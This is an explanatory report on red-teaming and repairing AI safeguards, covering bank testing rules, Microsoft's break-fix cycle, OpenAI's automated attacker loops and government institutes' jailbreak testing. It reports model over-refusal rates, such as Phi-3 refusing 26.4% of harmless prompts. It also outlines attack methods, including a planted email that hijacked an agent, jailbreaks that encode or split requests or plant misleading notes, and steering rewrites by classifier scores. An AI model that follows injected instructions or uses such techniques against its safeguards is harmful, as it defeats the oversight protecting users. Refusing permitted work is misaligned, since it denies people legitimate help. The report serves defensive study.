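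### Frozen versions, outside attackers and reviewed repairs

If the system is frozen during the exercise, the attack success rate describes one specific version. When 15% of attacks succeed against version 3.2, an auditor can load that version and repeat the test. If the blue team changes the controls six times during the exercise, the overall success rate doesn't describe any version that the company will release.

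Freezing the controls also lets testers compare products. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft's red team ran the same tests on Phi-3 and on three openly available models from other developers. The results would have been hard to interpret if Phi-3's controls had been changing during the tests.

But a single test seldom has both a frozen system and unwarned defenders, so people who credit sequential testing with both advantages are usually combining two different tests. The European tests run on a bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and no bank can put off its software updates for that long. A candidate model in a laboratory is easy to freeze, but it has no analysts monitoring it.

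Attackers who take no part in the repairs are also less likely to adopt the developers' view of what could go wrong. Microsoft's red team worked independently of the team that trained Phi-3. It chose its harm categories from a company-wide standard, and these didn't necessarily match those in the training data, so it could find problems the trainers hadn't prepared for.

The European Commission requires firms to hire outside testers for every third test and to always use an outside company to research likely attackers. In-house testers must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year, and the firm needs a policy on their conflicts of interest.

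Repairs can also get a more careful review when they don't have to be finished the same afternoon. Under the Commission's rules, a bank's repair plan must cover the cause of each weakness, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. Where relevant, it must also cover the risks of the repair itself. For an AI filter, those would include the risk of blocking harmless requests.

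| | Joint exercise | Sequential testing |
|---|---|---|
| What defenders know | The attack, its timing and its target | Nothing if the test is covert; otherwise, that a test is under way |
| Does the system change during the test? | Yes, after each successful attack | No, if the developers can freeze it |
| Time to repair | Minutes or hours for thresholds, prompts and permissions; days or weeks for retraining | Usually weeks or months; days if the rounds are short |
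| What the result proves | A particular change stopped the attacks that the teams ran | How one version, and sometimes its unwarned staff, withstood a particular group of attackers |
| Typical output | Changed controls, with scores from before and after | A ranked report, a repair plan and a later retest |
| Main weakness | The repair may fit only the attacks on show, and staff behave differently when they expect an attack | Weaknesses stay open in the meantime, and the result may describe a version that has gone out of use |

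### Covert first, then joint: the European banks

European supervisors require both approaches, in a fixed order. DORA sets the legal requirements, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a detailed handbook for meeting them. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming.

| Stage | Time limit | Does the blue team know? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on live systems | At least 12 weeks | No |
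| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Yes |
| Blue team's report, replay of the attack and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | Yes |
| Summary and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports contain the required information | Yes |

Under TIBER-EU, the red and blue teams must work together after the covert attack. They first replay what each team did, then hold a purple teaming exercise on topics they choose together, drawing on the weaknesses the red team found and, where relevant, anything it couldn't test. The ECB made purple teaming mandatory when it updated the framework in early 2025 to match DORA. The ECB also says in its guidance that purple teaming should not replace the covert phase.

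Before the attack phase ends, the red and blue teams may work together only in exceptional circumstances, when the test can't otherwise continue, and only with the authority's prior approval. The blue team spotting something isn't enough to justify it. According to the ECB, the control team (the few insiders who know about the test) can pause the attack until the defenders relax, or explain the activity with a cover story, such as a routine local security test.

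If the switch goes ahead, the ECB describes three ways of working. In "catch-and-release", the blue team reports what it detects, the red team confirms that the activity is part of the test, and the blue team undoes its block so that the attack can continue. In a war game, the defenders know what the attackers are after and try to stop them. In a collaborative proof of concept, the teams jointly demonstrate a weakness that would be too dangerous for the red team to exploit alone. The time they spend counts towards the 12-week minimum.

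Even this very formal version of sequential testing allows urgent repairs. If the red team discovers a critical weakness during the covert phase, the ECB lets the control team start fixing it immediately, in close consultation with the authority's test manager and with as little effect on the test as possible.

Less serious weaknesses can wait much longer. If the attack lasts 12 weeks and the bank uses all the time it has afterwards, the repair plan for a weakness found on the first day arrives about 30 weeks later, plus the time the authority takes to assess the reports. The purple teaming session may take place 22 weeks after the first attack, although the ECB wants it held while the details are fresh.

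The scheme suits banks, whose main systems change slowly and which normally take such a test about once every three years. An AI developer may have replaced its model before the repair plan is due. Attacking first and fixing afterwards would still make sense for an AI system, but the developer would need a much shorter timetable.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used shorter rounds of attack and retraining in 2024 for its Phi-3 models, and called the method a "break-fix" cycle. As *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* explains, each round had five stages:

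1. Staff collected examples of safe behaviour for training.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary training material.
3. They ran automatic tests on several versions and chose the best candidates.
4. The independent red team attacked those candidates.
5. Staff used the test results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, which guided the next round of training.

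The red team played two kinds of attacker: an ordinary user who asks directly for something harmful, and a slightly more skilled one who uses simple disguises and publicly known jailbreaks. Both tried single requests and longer conversations. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and the red team checked the scores by hand.

Microsoft then ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before any safety training and again after several rounds. Harmful output fell by 75% on average, but this doesn't show how much repeating the cycle helped. Measuring that would also require testing models that had been through only one round. The prompts were also an easier test than held-out attacks would have been, because the same red team's findings had guided the training.

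Repeated review didn't stop the models from refusing harmless prompts, either. Microsoft tested them on XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. Meta's Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

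Microsoft followed Phi-3 with Phi-3.5 in August 2024. The red team had tested Phi-3 only in English, so it brought in fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch to test one of the new models. In every language tested, including English, the model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but longer role-playing conversations led it to produce harmful material.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Microsoft again combined safety training, red teaming and automatic tests for Phi-4, in December 2024. In Microsoft's jailbreak test, 7.3% of Phi-4's responses were harmful, compared with between 10.7% and 12.3% for the Phi-3 models. But when the model had to continue a harmful text, 3.6% of its responses reached the threshold for more serious harm, compared with 1% or less for Phi-3. Phi-4 is a different model, so these figures can't show whether the safety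 process had improved. Keeping the test fixed was still useful, because without the older scores nobody would have known that one kind of failure had become more common.

### Do the reports go unread?

Critics of sequential testing often complain that organisations ignore its reports. Majumdar and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn about performative red teaming, but they don't count how many reports are ignored. SCYTHE, which promotes joint exercises, makes much the same complaint about them. If both are right, the order of attack and repair matters less than whether anyone has to respond to the findings.

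Under the European rules, the blue team must list what it detected at each step of the attack, supply the matching log entries, and assess the red team's recommendations. To do this, it has to read the red team's report. The repair plan then names who is responsible for each repair.

However, the rules are less strict about finishing the repairs. The test ends when the authority issues an attestation, a document confirming that the bank carried out the test properly. Under the ECB's rules, this happens after the authority has approved the repair plan, so a bank can receive its attestation before finishing the repairs. Supervisors may follow up later, but the framework doesn't require them to.

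Short rounds address a different problem, the delay between finding a weakness and fixing it. Suppose the attack lasts *A* working days, the report takes *R*, the ranking *K* and the repair *F*. If the red team finds weaknesses at a steady rate, the average weakness stays open for *A*/2 + *R* + *K* + *F* working days after discovery.

The table below uses invented figures. The long round has 20 days of attack, 10 for the report and 5 for ranking. The short round has 3 days of attack, 1 for the report and 1 for ranking. Changing a threshold takes less than an hour, and retraining the model takes 10 days.

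| | Long round | Short round | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before repair begins | 25 days | 3.5 days | Under an hour |
| New threshold ready after | 25 days | 3.5 days | The same day |
| Retrained model ready after | 35 days | 13.5 days | About 10 days |

Short rounds remove most of the delay in both cases. The joint exercise still has a clear advantage for adjusting a threshold, since it saves 3.5 days on a job that takes minutes. Retraining takes nearly 14 days with the same saving available, and the developers may reasonably prefer to use that time for an independent attack and a proper ranking. Microsoft's cycle made sense for Phi-3 because the repair was more training, which no one could have completed during a live session.

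Short rounds leave attackers less time. The European Commission set its 12-week minimum so that testers could carry out every stage of a realistic attack, from gathering information to reaching the target. A red team with three days will mostly miss weaknesses that take longer to find. It can get further by continuing unfinished attacks in the next round, but each new version may undo part of its preparation.

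## The case for an automated loop of attack and repair

A joint exercise can cut the wait for a repair to minutes, but only while the exercise is running. Once it ends, nobody tests the new threshold. Some practitioners therefore want programs to attack the system continuously, propose a repair for each successful attack, and rerun the tests. People would still choose the goals, set the limits on both error rates, and approve each release.

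With the office assistant, the attacking program might write thousands of malicious supplier pages overnight. In the morning the system owner would find a retrained classifier, its test scores and a request for approval.

### The complaint about slow handovers

A May article in The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, says defenders lose most of their time in handoffs between teams. A message sits unread, someone emails a report for review, and the blue team rewrites the red team's script by hand. The article proposes a chain of AI agents that would run the tests, deploy low-risk fixes, open tickets for moderate-risk ones and refer the rest to people.

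The writer, Sıla Özeren Hacıoğlu, works for Picus Security, which sells automated security testing, and the article ends by advertising an event with the company's chief technology officer. Özeren Hacıoğlu claims that an AI-assisted attacker can compromise a system in 73 seconds, while defenders usually need at least 24 hours to deploy a fix. The article gives no source for either figure.

The article also says the mean time between the publication of a software vulnerability and a working exploit fell from 56 days in 2024 to about 10 hours in 2026, based on 3,532 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. This figure probably comes from a project launched by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, to which the wiki entry *Zero Day Clock* attributes 3,533 pairs. The project's median for 2024 was far lower than the mean, at 4 hours, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. VulnCheck's *State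 of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) instead measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on the company's list of exploited vulnerabilities. That median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

Attackers seem to be getting faster, but a figure of 10 hours would justify much more automation than one of 80 days. These figures also concern ordinary software flaws, not filters that an attacker can get past by rewording a prompt, so they are weak evidence of how quickly defenders of AI systems have to react.

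The proposal also depends on sorting fixes correctly by risk. A program could reasonably classify lowering a threshold as low risk because the change is easy to undo, even though it can block many harmless requests.

### How OpenAI's loop for Atlas works

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent mode can read pages, click and type for the user, which exposes it to prompt injections in web pages, emails and shared documents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop for finding these attacks and repairing the agent:

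1. OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful injections.
2. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.
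5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
6. Staff use the same records to improve the monitor, the safety instructions and other safeguards around the agent.

The record in step 3 is much more useful than a simple "failed". A harmful task may take dozens of steps, and the record shows how far the agent got and why it stopped. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over criminals.

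In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that after the update the agent catches this injection and asks the user what to do.

OpenAI said that the attacker had found strategies missing from its human red teaming and from outside reports, and that it had already released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. It did not publish an attack success rate before or after the update, a false positive rate, or the time between finding an attack and releasing the repair. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on the company's heavy investment in "rapid response loops", but outsiders cannot judge the speed of those loops without that last figure.

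OpenAI's blog post *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) gave more numbers, although not for the Atlas update. It introduced a stronger attacker model, also called GPT-Red, that was trained against many defender models at once. In a copy of a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat itself rather than in a web page or file.

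That last figure shows how GPT-5.6 handles an opponent whose attacks it has trained on. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports harder tests. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole groups of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. But those people were targeting older models and had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

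GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. This answers some of the doubts about simulators, since the attacks worked outside one. However, the automated search finished before the repair did, and OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for the machine when it published the result.

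OpenAI doesn't expect retraining to solve the whole problem. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that developers should limit the damage from successful attacks, because filters usually miss well-developed attacks. One of OpenAI's controls detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. More training examples alone would not have produced that control, because someone first had to decide that such transfers needed a check.

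### A gate between retraining and release

An automated loop can produce a new classifier every night, but some may be bad. Training on new attacks changes how a classifier scores everything else, so it may start to miss attacks it used to catch. A gated retraining loop tests each new classifier and blocks its release if it catches fewer old attacks or stops too many harmless requests.

A candidate classifier passes only if it catches at least as large a share of the old attacks as the current classifier does, and its false positive rate is no higher than the system owner will accept. It should also catch a useful share of the new attacks, or there is no reason to release it.

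The numbers in this example are invented, with a false positive budget of 50 in 10,000 requests.

| Test | Current classifier | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks caught | 0 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Old attacks caught | 1,900 of 2,000 | 1,840 of 2,000 | 1,905 of 2,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 40 of 10,000 | 45 of 10,000 | 48 of 10,000 |
| Result | In use | Rejected | Passes |

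Candidate A catches more new attacks but misses 60 more old ones, so the gate rejects it. Candidate B passes, but it may catch 35 more old attacks of one type and miss 30 more of another. The total would not show that loss, so the loop should also compare results by type.

An automated loop can submit so many candidates that a bad classifier eventually passes by luck, a risk that a human team would rarely face. Suppose a candidate's true false positive rate is 0.6%, slightly over the budget. In a sample of 10,000 harmless requests, it would block about 60 on average, but about 11% of the time it would block 50 or fewer and so pass. If the loop submits 20 such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90% (1 − 0.89²⁰). The system owner can reduce this risk by testing the winning candidate once more on held-out attacks and fresh harmless requests.

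Rajesh Khanna Bolloju outlines a gated loop in the abstract of a conference talk published by SecWest. His classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its writer wants and how the writer has disguised that aim. His team had no collection of real attacks to start with, so it generated artificial ones and used an automatic judge to check their labels. AI agents now attack the live classifier, and the team retrains it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. Bolloju gives no results in the abstract, but he says that machines report so many findings that sorting out the false alarms becomes a job in itself.

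### Training attacker and defender together

The Atlas loop trains the defender against an attacker model that has already learned to break it. Researchers have also trained both at the same time, so that each improvement in one makes the other's task harder.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model then labels the exchange. The attacker scores if the defender gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

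In their theoretical argument, Liu and colleagues assume that the judge gives a plain refusal a score of zero, an unsafe answer less than zero and a safe, useful answer more than zero. The defender can always refuse, so it never has to accept an average below zero. If any prompt still produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to it. No such prompt can therefore exist at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. But the guarantee covers only what the judge counts as unsafe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

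For comparison, they also trained a defender on a fixed collection of attacks. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of one set of disguised harmful prompts. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and joint training reduced it to 37.2%. The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training requests, so a less familiar set might show a smaller gain. The jointly trained model also answered slightly fewer of the disguised harmless requests, 96.9% against the original's 99.2%.

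In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection against agents that use tools. Their attacker can place several injections during one task and revise the later ones after seeing how the agent responds. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B agent in several ways and tested each version on 1,187 attacked tasks in seven simulated settings, including banking and shopping. A task counts as safely completed only if the agent finishes it and the attack fails.

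| Version of the agent | Attack success rate | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained jointly with an attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained jointly, with past opponents mixed in | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then trained on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The demonstrations account for most of the improvement. The researchers had two stronger models complete tasks under attack from the jointly trained attackers, and kept only the runs in which the model finished the task safely. They also tested the original agent, without any joint training, on demonstrations recorded under fixed attacks. Attacks on it succeeded 15.0% of the time, less often than after joint training alone. The rate fell to 6.0% with demonstrations recorded under the jointly trained attackers, and to about 0.3% when the agent had also been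 jointly trained. Joint training therefore helped mainly by producing better attacks to learn from and a better agent to start with. A developer whose own model is already the strongest available would have no stronger model to provide demonstrations.

### Narrow attackers and mistaken judges

An attacker model that finds one reliable trick tends to repeat it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained the two together, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem with a single defender, and found that training against a varied group encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

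This handles the problem of repetition well, but it doesn't help with attacks outside the rules of the exercise. GPT-Red normally edits one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

A mistaken judge can do more damage, because the loop trains on its verdicts. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A loop that learned from this result would teach the defender to avoid Chinese, making the product worse because of an error in the checking program.

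*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent inside a model that simulates web pages. The judge reads the same untrusted pages as the agent, so an injection could in principle mislead both. The simulator may also remove a button that the task requires, and the judge would then count the failure against the agent.

Developers can use several judges and check the real outcome wherever possible. Zhang and colleagues' checking programs inspect the agent's actions or the final state of the system, which is more reliable than asking another model whether the answer looks safe. Liu and colleagues repeated their training on a smaller model with a newer judge from another developer, and 8 of 11 scores improved. The two that got worse both measured how often the model answered harmless requests. Changing the judge can therefore change how cautious the product becomes, so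 the system owner should approve that choice too.

### Familiar opponents and absent people

A defender may learn to beat its training partner without becoming much safer against anyone else. Mixing in past opponents helps a little, as Zhang and colleagues' table shows, but an outside attacker is a better test. Hashmi and colleagues tested their agent against Kimi-K3, a powerful model that had taken no part in the training. The agent completed 30.7% of tasks under attack, up from 23.0% before training. This was a relative gain of 33.6%, but the agent still failed nearly seven tasks in ten. An outside program that plans its attacks over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time against the jointly trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 76%.

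Outside attackers can also keep trying. When Zhang and colleagues allowed eight attempts per task instead of one, using attackers saved from training, the success rate against their final agent rose from about 0.3% to 5.0%. *SecPO* (2026) reports a tougher test of a different defence that also includes training against attacks. With 800 attempts per task, a strong adaptive attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. The improvement is large, but 8.8% is still too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

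Automation also removes the conversation between attackers and defenders. A loop that runs without analysts can't test how they handle alerts, and people working together may look for repairs in more places than an automated loop would. OpenAI says vulnerability reports from the UK's AI Security Institute led to changes in its products, policy enforcement and classifiers.

Supporters of automation reply that programs can handle repetitive work and free people for unusual cases. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red, and according to The Hacker News article, every automated step will leave a visible record. But people can ignore a record on a console as easily as a report. For the blue team to keep learning from attacks, someone has to set aside time to read a sample of them and ask why the controls failed.

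## Do joint exercises strengthen safeguards in practice?

The best documented cases of attackers and defenders working together on AI safeguards date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced AI systems, access to their defences.

Neither company calls this work purple teaming. Most of it ran over weeks or months instead of in one room, and the attackers and defenders worked for different organisations. But the attackers could often see how the defences reacted, and the defenders made changes during the testing.

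### OpenAI and the UK institute

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT Agent browses the web and runs programs to carry out tasks for its user. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the safeguards an attacker had to get past. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which rated how dangerous each response was and determined whether the user could see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban.

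The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks with far more help than a customer would get. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the monitoring model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before reaching a verdict. OpenAI also switched off individual protections for them, including account bans.

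All this saved the testers time. They could read the monitor's reasoning to see why an attack failed instead of guessing, and they could switch off one layer to study the next without having to beat both at once. Because they didn't risk being banned, they could fail as often as necessary.

The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week and discussed specific problems between rounds, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what the institute found. This made the work more of a joint exercise than Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3. A supporter of sequential testing could still fairly claim the OpenAI case, because both projects alternated between attack and repair.

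By 17 July, when OpenAI published the system card, the institute had found seven universal attacks in four rounds. The early rounds used an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. It planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

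Over the whole period, the institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to repairs in the product, in policy enforcement and in the classifiers. One group of faults was in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Tuning the classifiers' thresholds would not have fixed these faults, and testers who attacked the model alone would have missed them.

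OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement, but it didn't publish the before and after scores. The system card gives results for the monitoring model on a deliberately difficult test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. Without the earlier version's results on the same test, readers can't tell how much the monitor had improved.

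OpenAI reports that the institute considers the full set of safeguards substantially stronger than before. Universal attacks were still possible towards the end, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing the attack.

That conclusion depends on account enforcement, which OpenAI had switched off for the institute's testers. The company tested enforcement separately by sending two days of red team traffic through its review process. Every active red teamer reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew about the test. Two days of open attacks are also easier to spot than attacks that a patient attacker spreads over several accounts and months.

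### A repair within one business day

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 looked more like sequential testing. The team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

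The flaws were of a kind familiar from ordinary software, and CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block their use. The team later found that it could get around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. A repair that fast almost certainly changed ordinary software or a filter, not the model. OpenAI doesn't describe the repair or say whether CAISI attacked the product again afterwards.

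This is the only case here with a published repair time. The repair was impressively fast, but the case is weak evidence for tuning controls during an attack. CAISI found the problem, reported it and left the repair to OpenAI. The repair was fast because people were ready to act on the report, which a company can arrange without a joint session. A short session might have missed the attack, since the flaws looked useless at first.

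### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company also supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

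The testers could also see the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores 0.8 or higher, and a tester rewrites an attack so that its score falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The classifier blocks both versions, so only a tester who sees the scores would know that the rewrite helped and that they should continue in the same direction. In the workflow for a joint exercise, this kind of telemetry helps the blue team find the fault, but Anthropic gave it to the attackers, who used it to find more faults.

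During critical phases, Anthropic and the institutes were in daily contact. The testers found that they could get past early classifiers by placing misleading notes in the text, and could hide a harmful request by encoding it or breaking it up in various ways. Anthropic says it patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the others.

Anthropic responded differently to one universal jailbreak, which disguised harmful exchanges in a way that its standard detection methods missed. It decided that the attack belonged to a wider class of weaknesses and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class, rather than train the classifier to recognise that disguise. Among these cases, this is the best documented example of a team addressing a design fault instead of tuning around it. It suggests that close contact with attackers needn't push defenders towards small, quick fixes,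 at least when the work lasts long enough for a redesign.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the redesign took or how many attacks succeeded before and after it. The institutes had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published its account.

The institutes' own accounts add little to what the companies reported. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies for the results. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. The institutes are unlikely to have recommended accounts they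 thought were false. However, both depend on voluntary agreements for access, which gives them some reason to be tactful, and neither published figures that would let an outsider check the companies' claims.

### The 2026 models

In May 2026, CAISI extended the arrangement to Google, Microsoft and xAI through new testing agreements, and its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The published results from 2026 are less reassuring than the 2025 accounts.

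In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited help for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that the institute's own findings match this account.

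OpenAI says that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside red teamers. That is useful, but it doesn't replace a retest by the people best placed to break the new version. They never got a working copy of it after the six hours of attack and several repairs.

GPT-5.6 followed later in the year. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the model's system card. OpenAI mitigated the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In the card, OpenAI promises to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again.

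The earlier work on OpenAI's safeguards mainly concerned biology, while the later tests concerned cyber attacks, where much legitimate work looks dangerous. The institute's testers had also had another year to improve, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The later results therefore don't show that OpenAI's safeguards had grown weaker since 2025. Still, a year of close collaboration hadn't made such jailbreaks hard for the institute to find. The repairs may well have made jailbreaking harder for less skilled attackers, but nobody published a measurement of that.

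The results look much better for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria. The testers could see which stage of the defences blocked an attempt. They had also worked with OpenAI on earlier models, so they knew its policies and safeguards.

The criteria were demanding. A jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI also measured how much the attack weakened the model's abilities. Measuring this is reasonable, because an attack is less dangerous if it leaves the model unable to write working code. But some attacks may have got through without meeting the criteria, even though the reported result was "none". OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four organisations spent, so their result can't be compared with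 UK AISI's six hours.

OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Those searches could draw on the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal policies, and one part of the wider automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them. It doesn't name any government institute in its description of the jailbreak testing. UK AISI published an evaluation of Astra in late September, but that evaluation covered unsanctioned attacks by the model itself in simulations.

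Only one outside test of Astra's safeguards includes figures for both harmful and harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio tested the finished safeguards, so the results can't show what any collaboration contributed.

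### When the red team works down the corridor

The government testers had their own employers and could report a serious weakness without upsetting their manager, but many red teamers can't. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The researchers found them through professional and social networks, then asked early participants to suggest others. The group included company employees, contractors and university researchers, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. The first two interviews were pilots, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

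In several organisations, the same people or units did both red and blue team work. One safety researcher described planning attacks, running them, writing up the results and recommending improvements. Another participant's team divided up simulated attacks each day, then worked out where the faults were and how to fix them. Ren and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to limited resources and partly to the need to keep adapting to new threats.

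When the attacker is also the defender, collaboration is in theory as close as possible, and nobody has to wait for a report. But this arrangement removes the check that a separate red team provides. The joint exercises that SCYTHE and others recommend assume two teams with different jobs.

Even separate teams can find it hard to stay independent inside one company. One participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another described managers who first enjoyed the red team's results and then angrily ordered it to stop. His team had found a way into the systems behind a weather forecasting product, and the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the product's basic design. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

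Starting red teaming late made matters worse. Eleven participants said it began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. At that point, developers welcome a new threshold but not a redesign. Anthropic's decision to restructure its safeguards is encouraging partly because the interviews suggest that developers can face strong pressure not to make such changes.

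Working closely with defenders can also narrow what attackers try. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, which makes them less creative and leads them into the "defense trap". OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, say inside knowledge helped the institutes find attacks that outsiders would have struggled to develop. Both accounts can be true, because knowing how a filter works helps attackers defeat it but may also distract them from routes that avoid it. The configuration faults at OpenAI were such routes, and UK AISI found them by testing the complete product.

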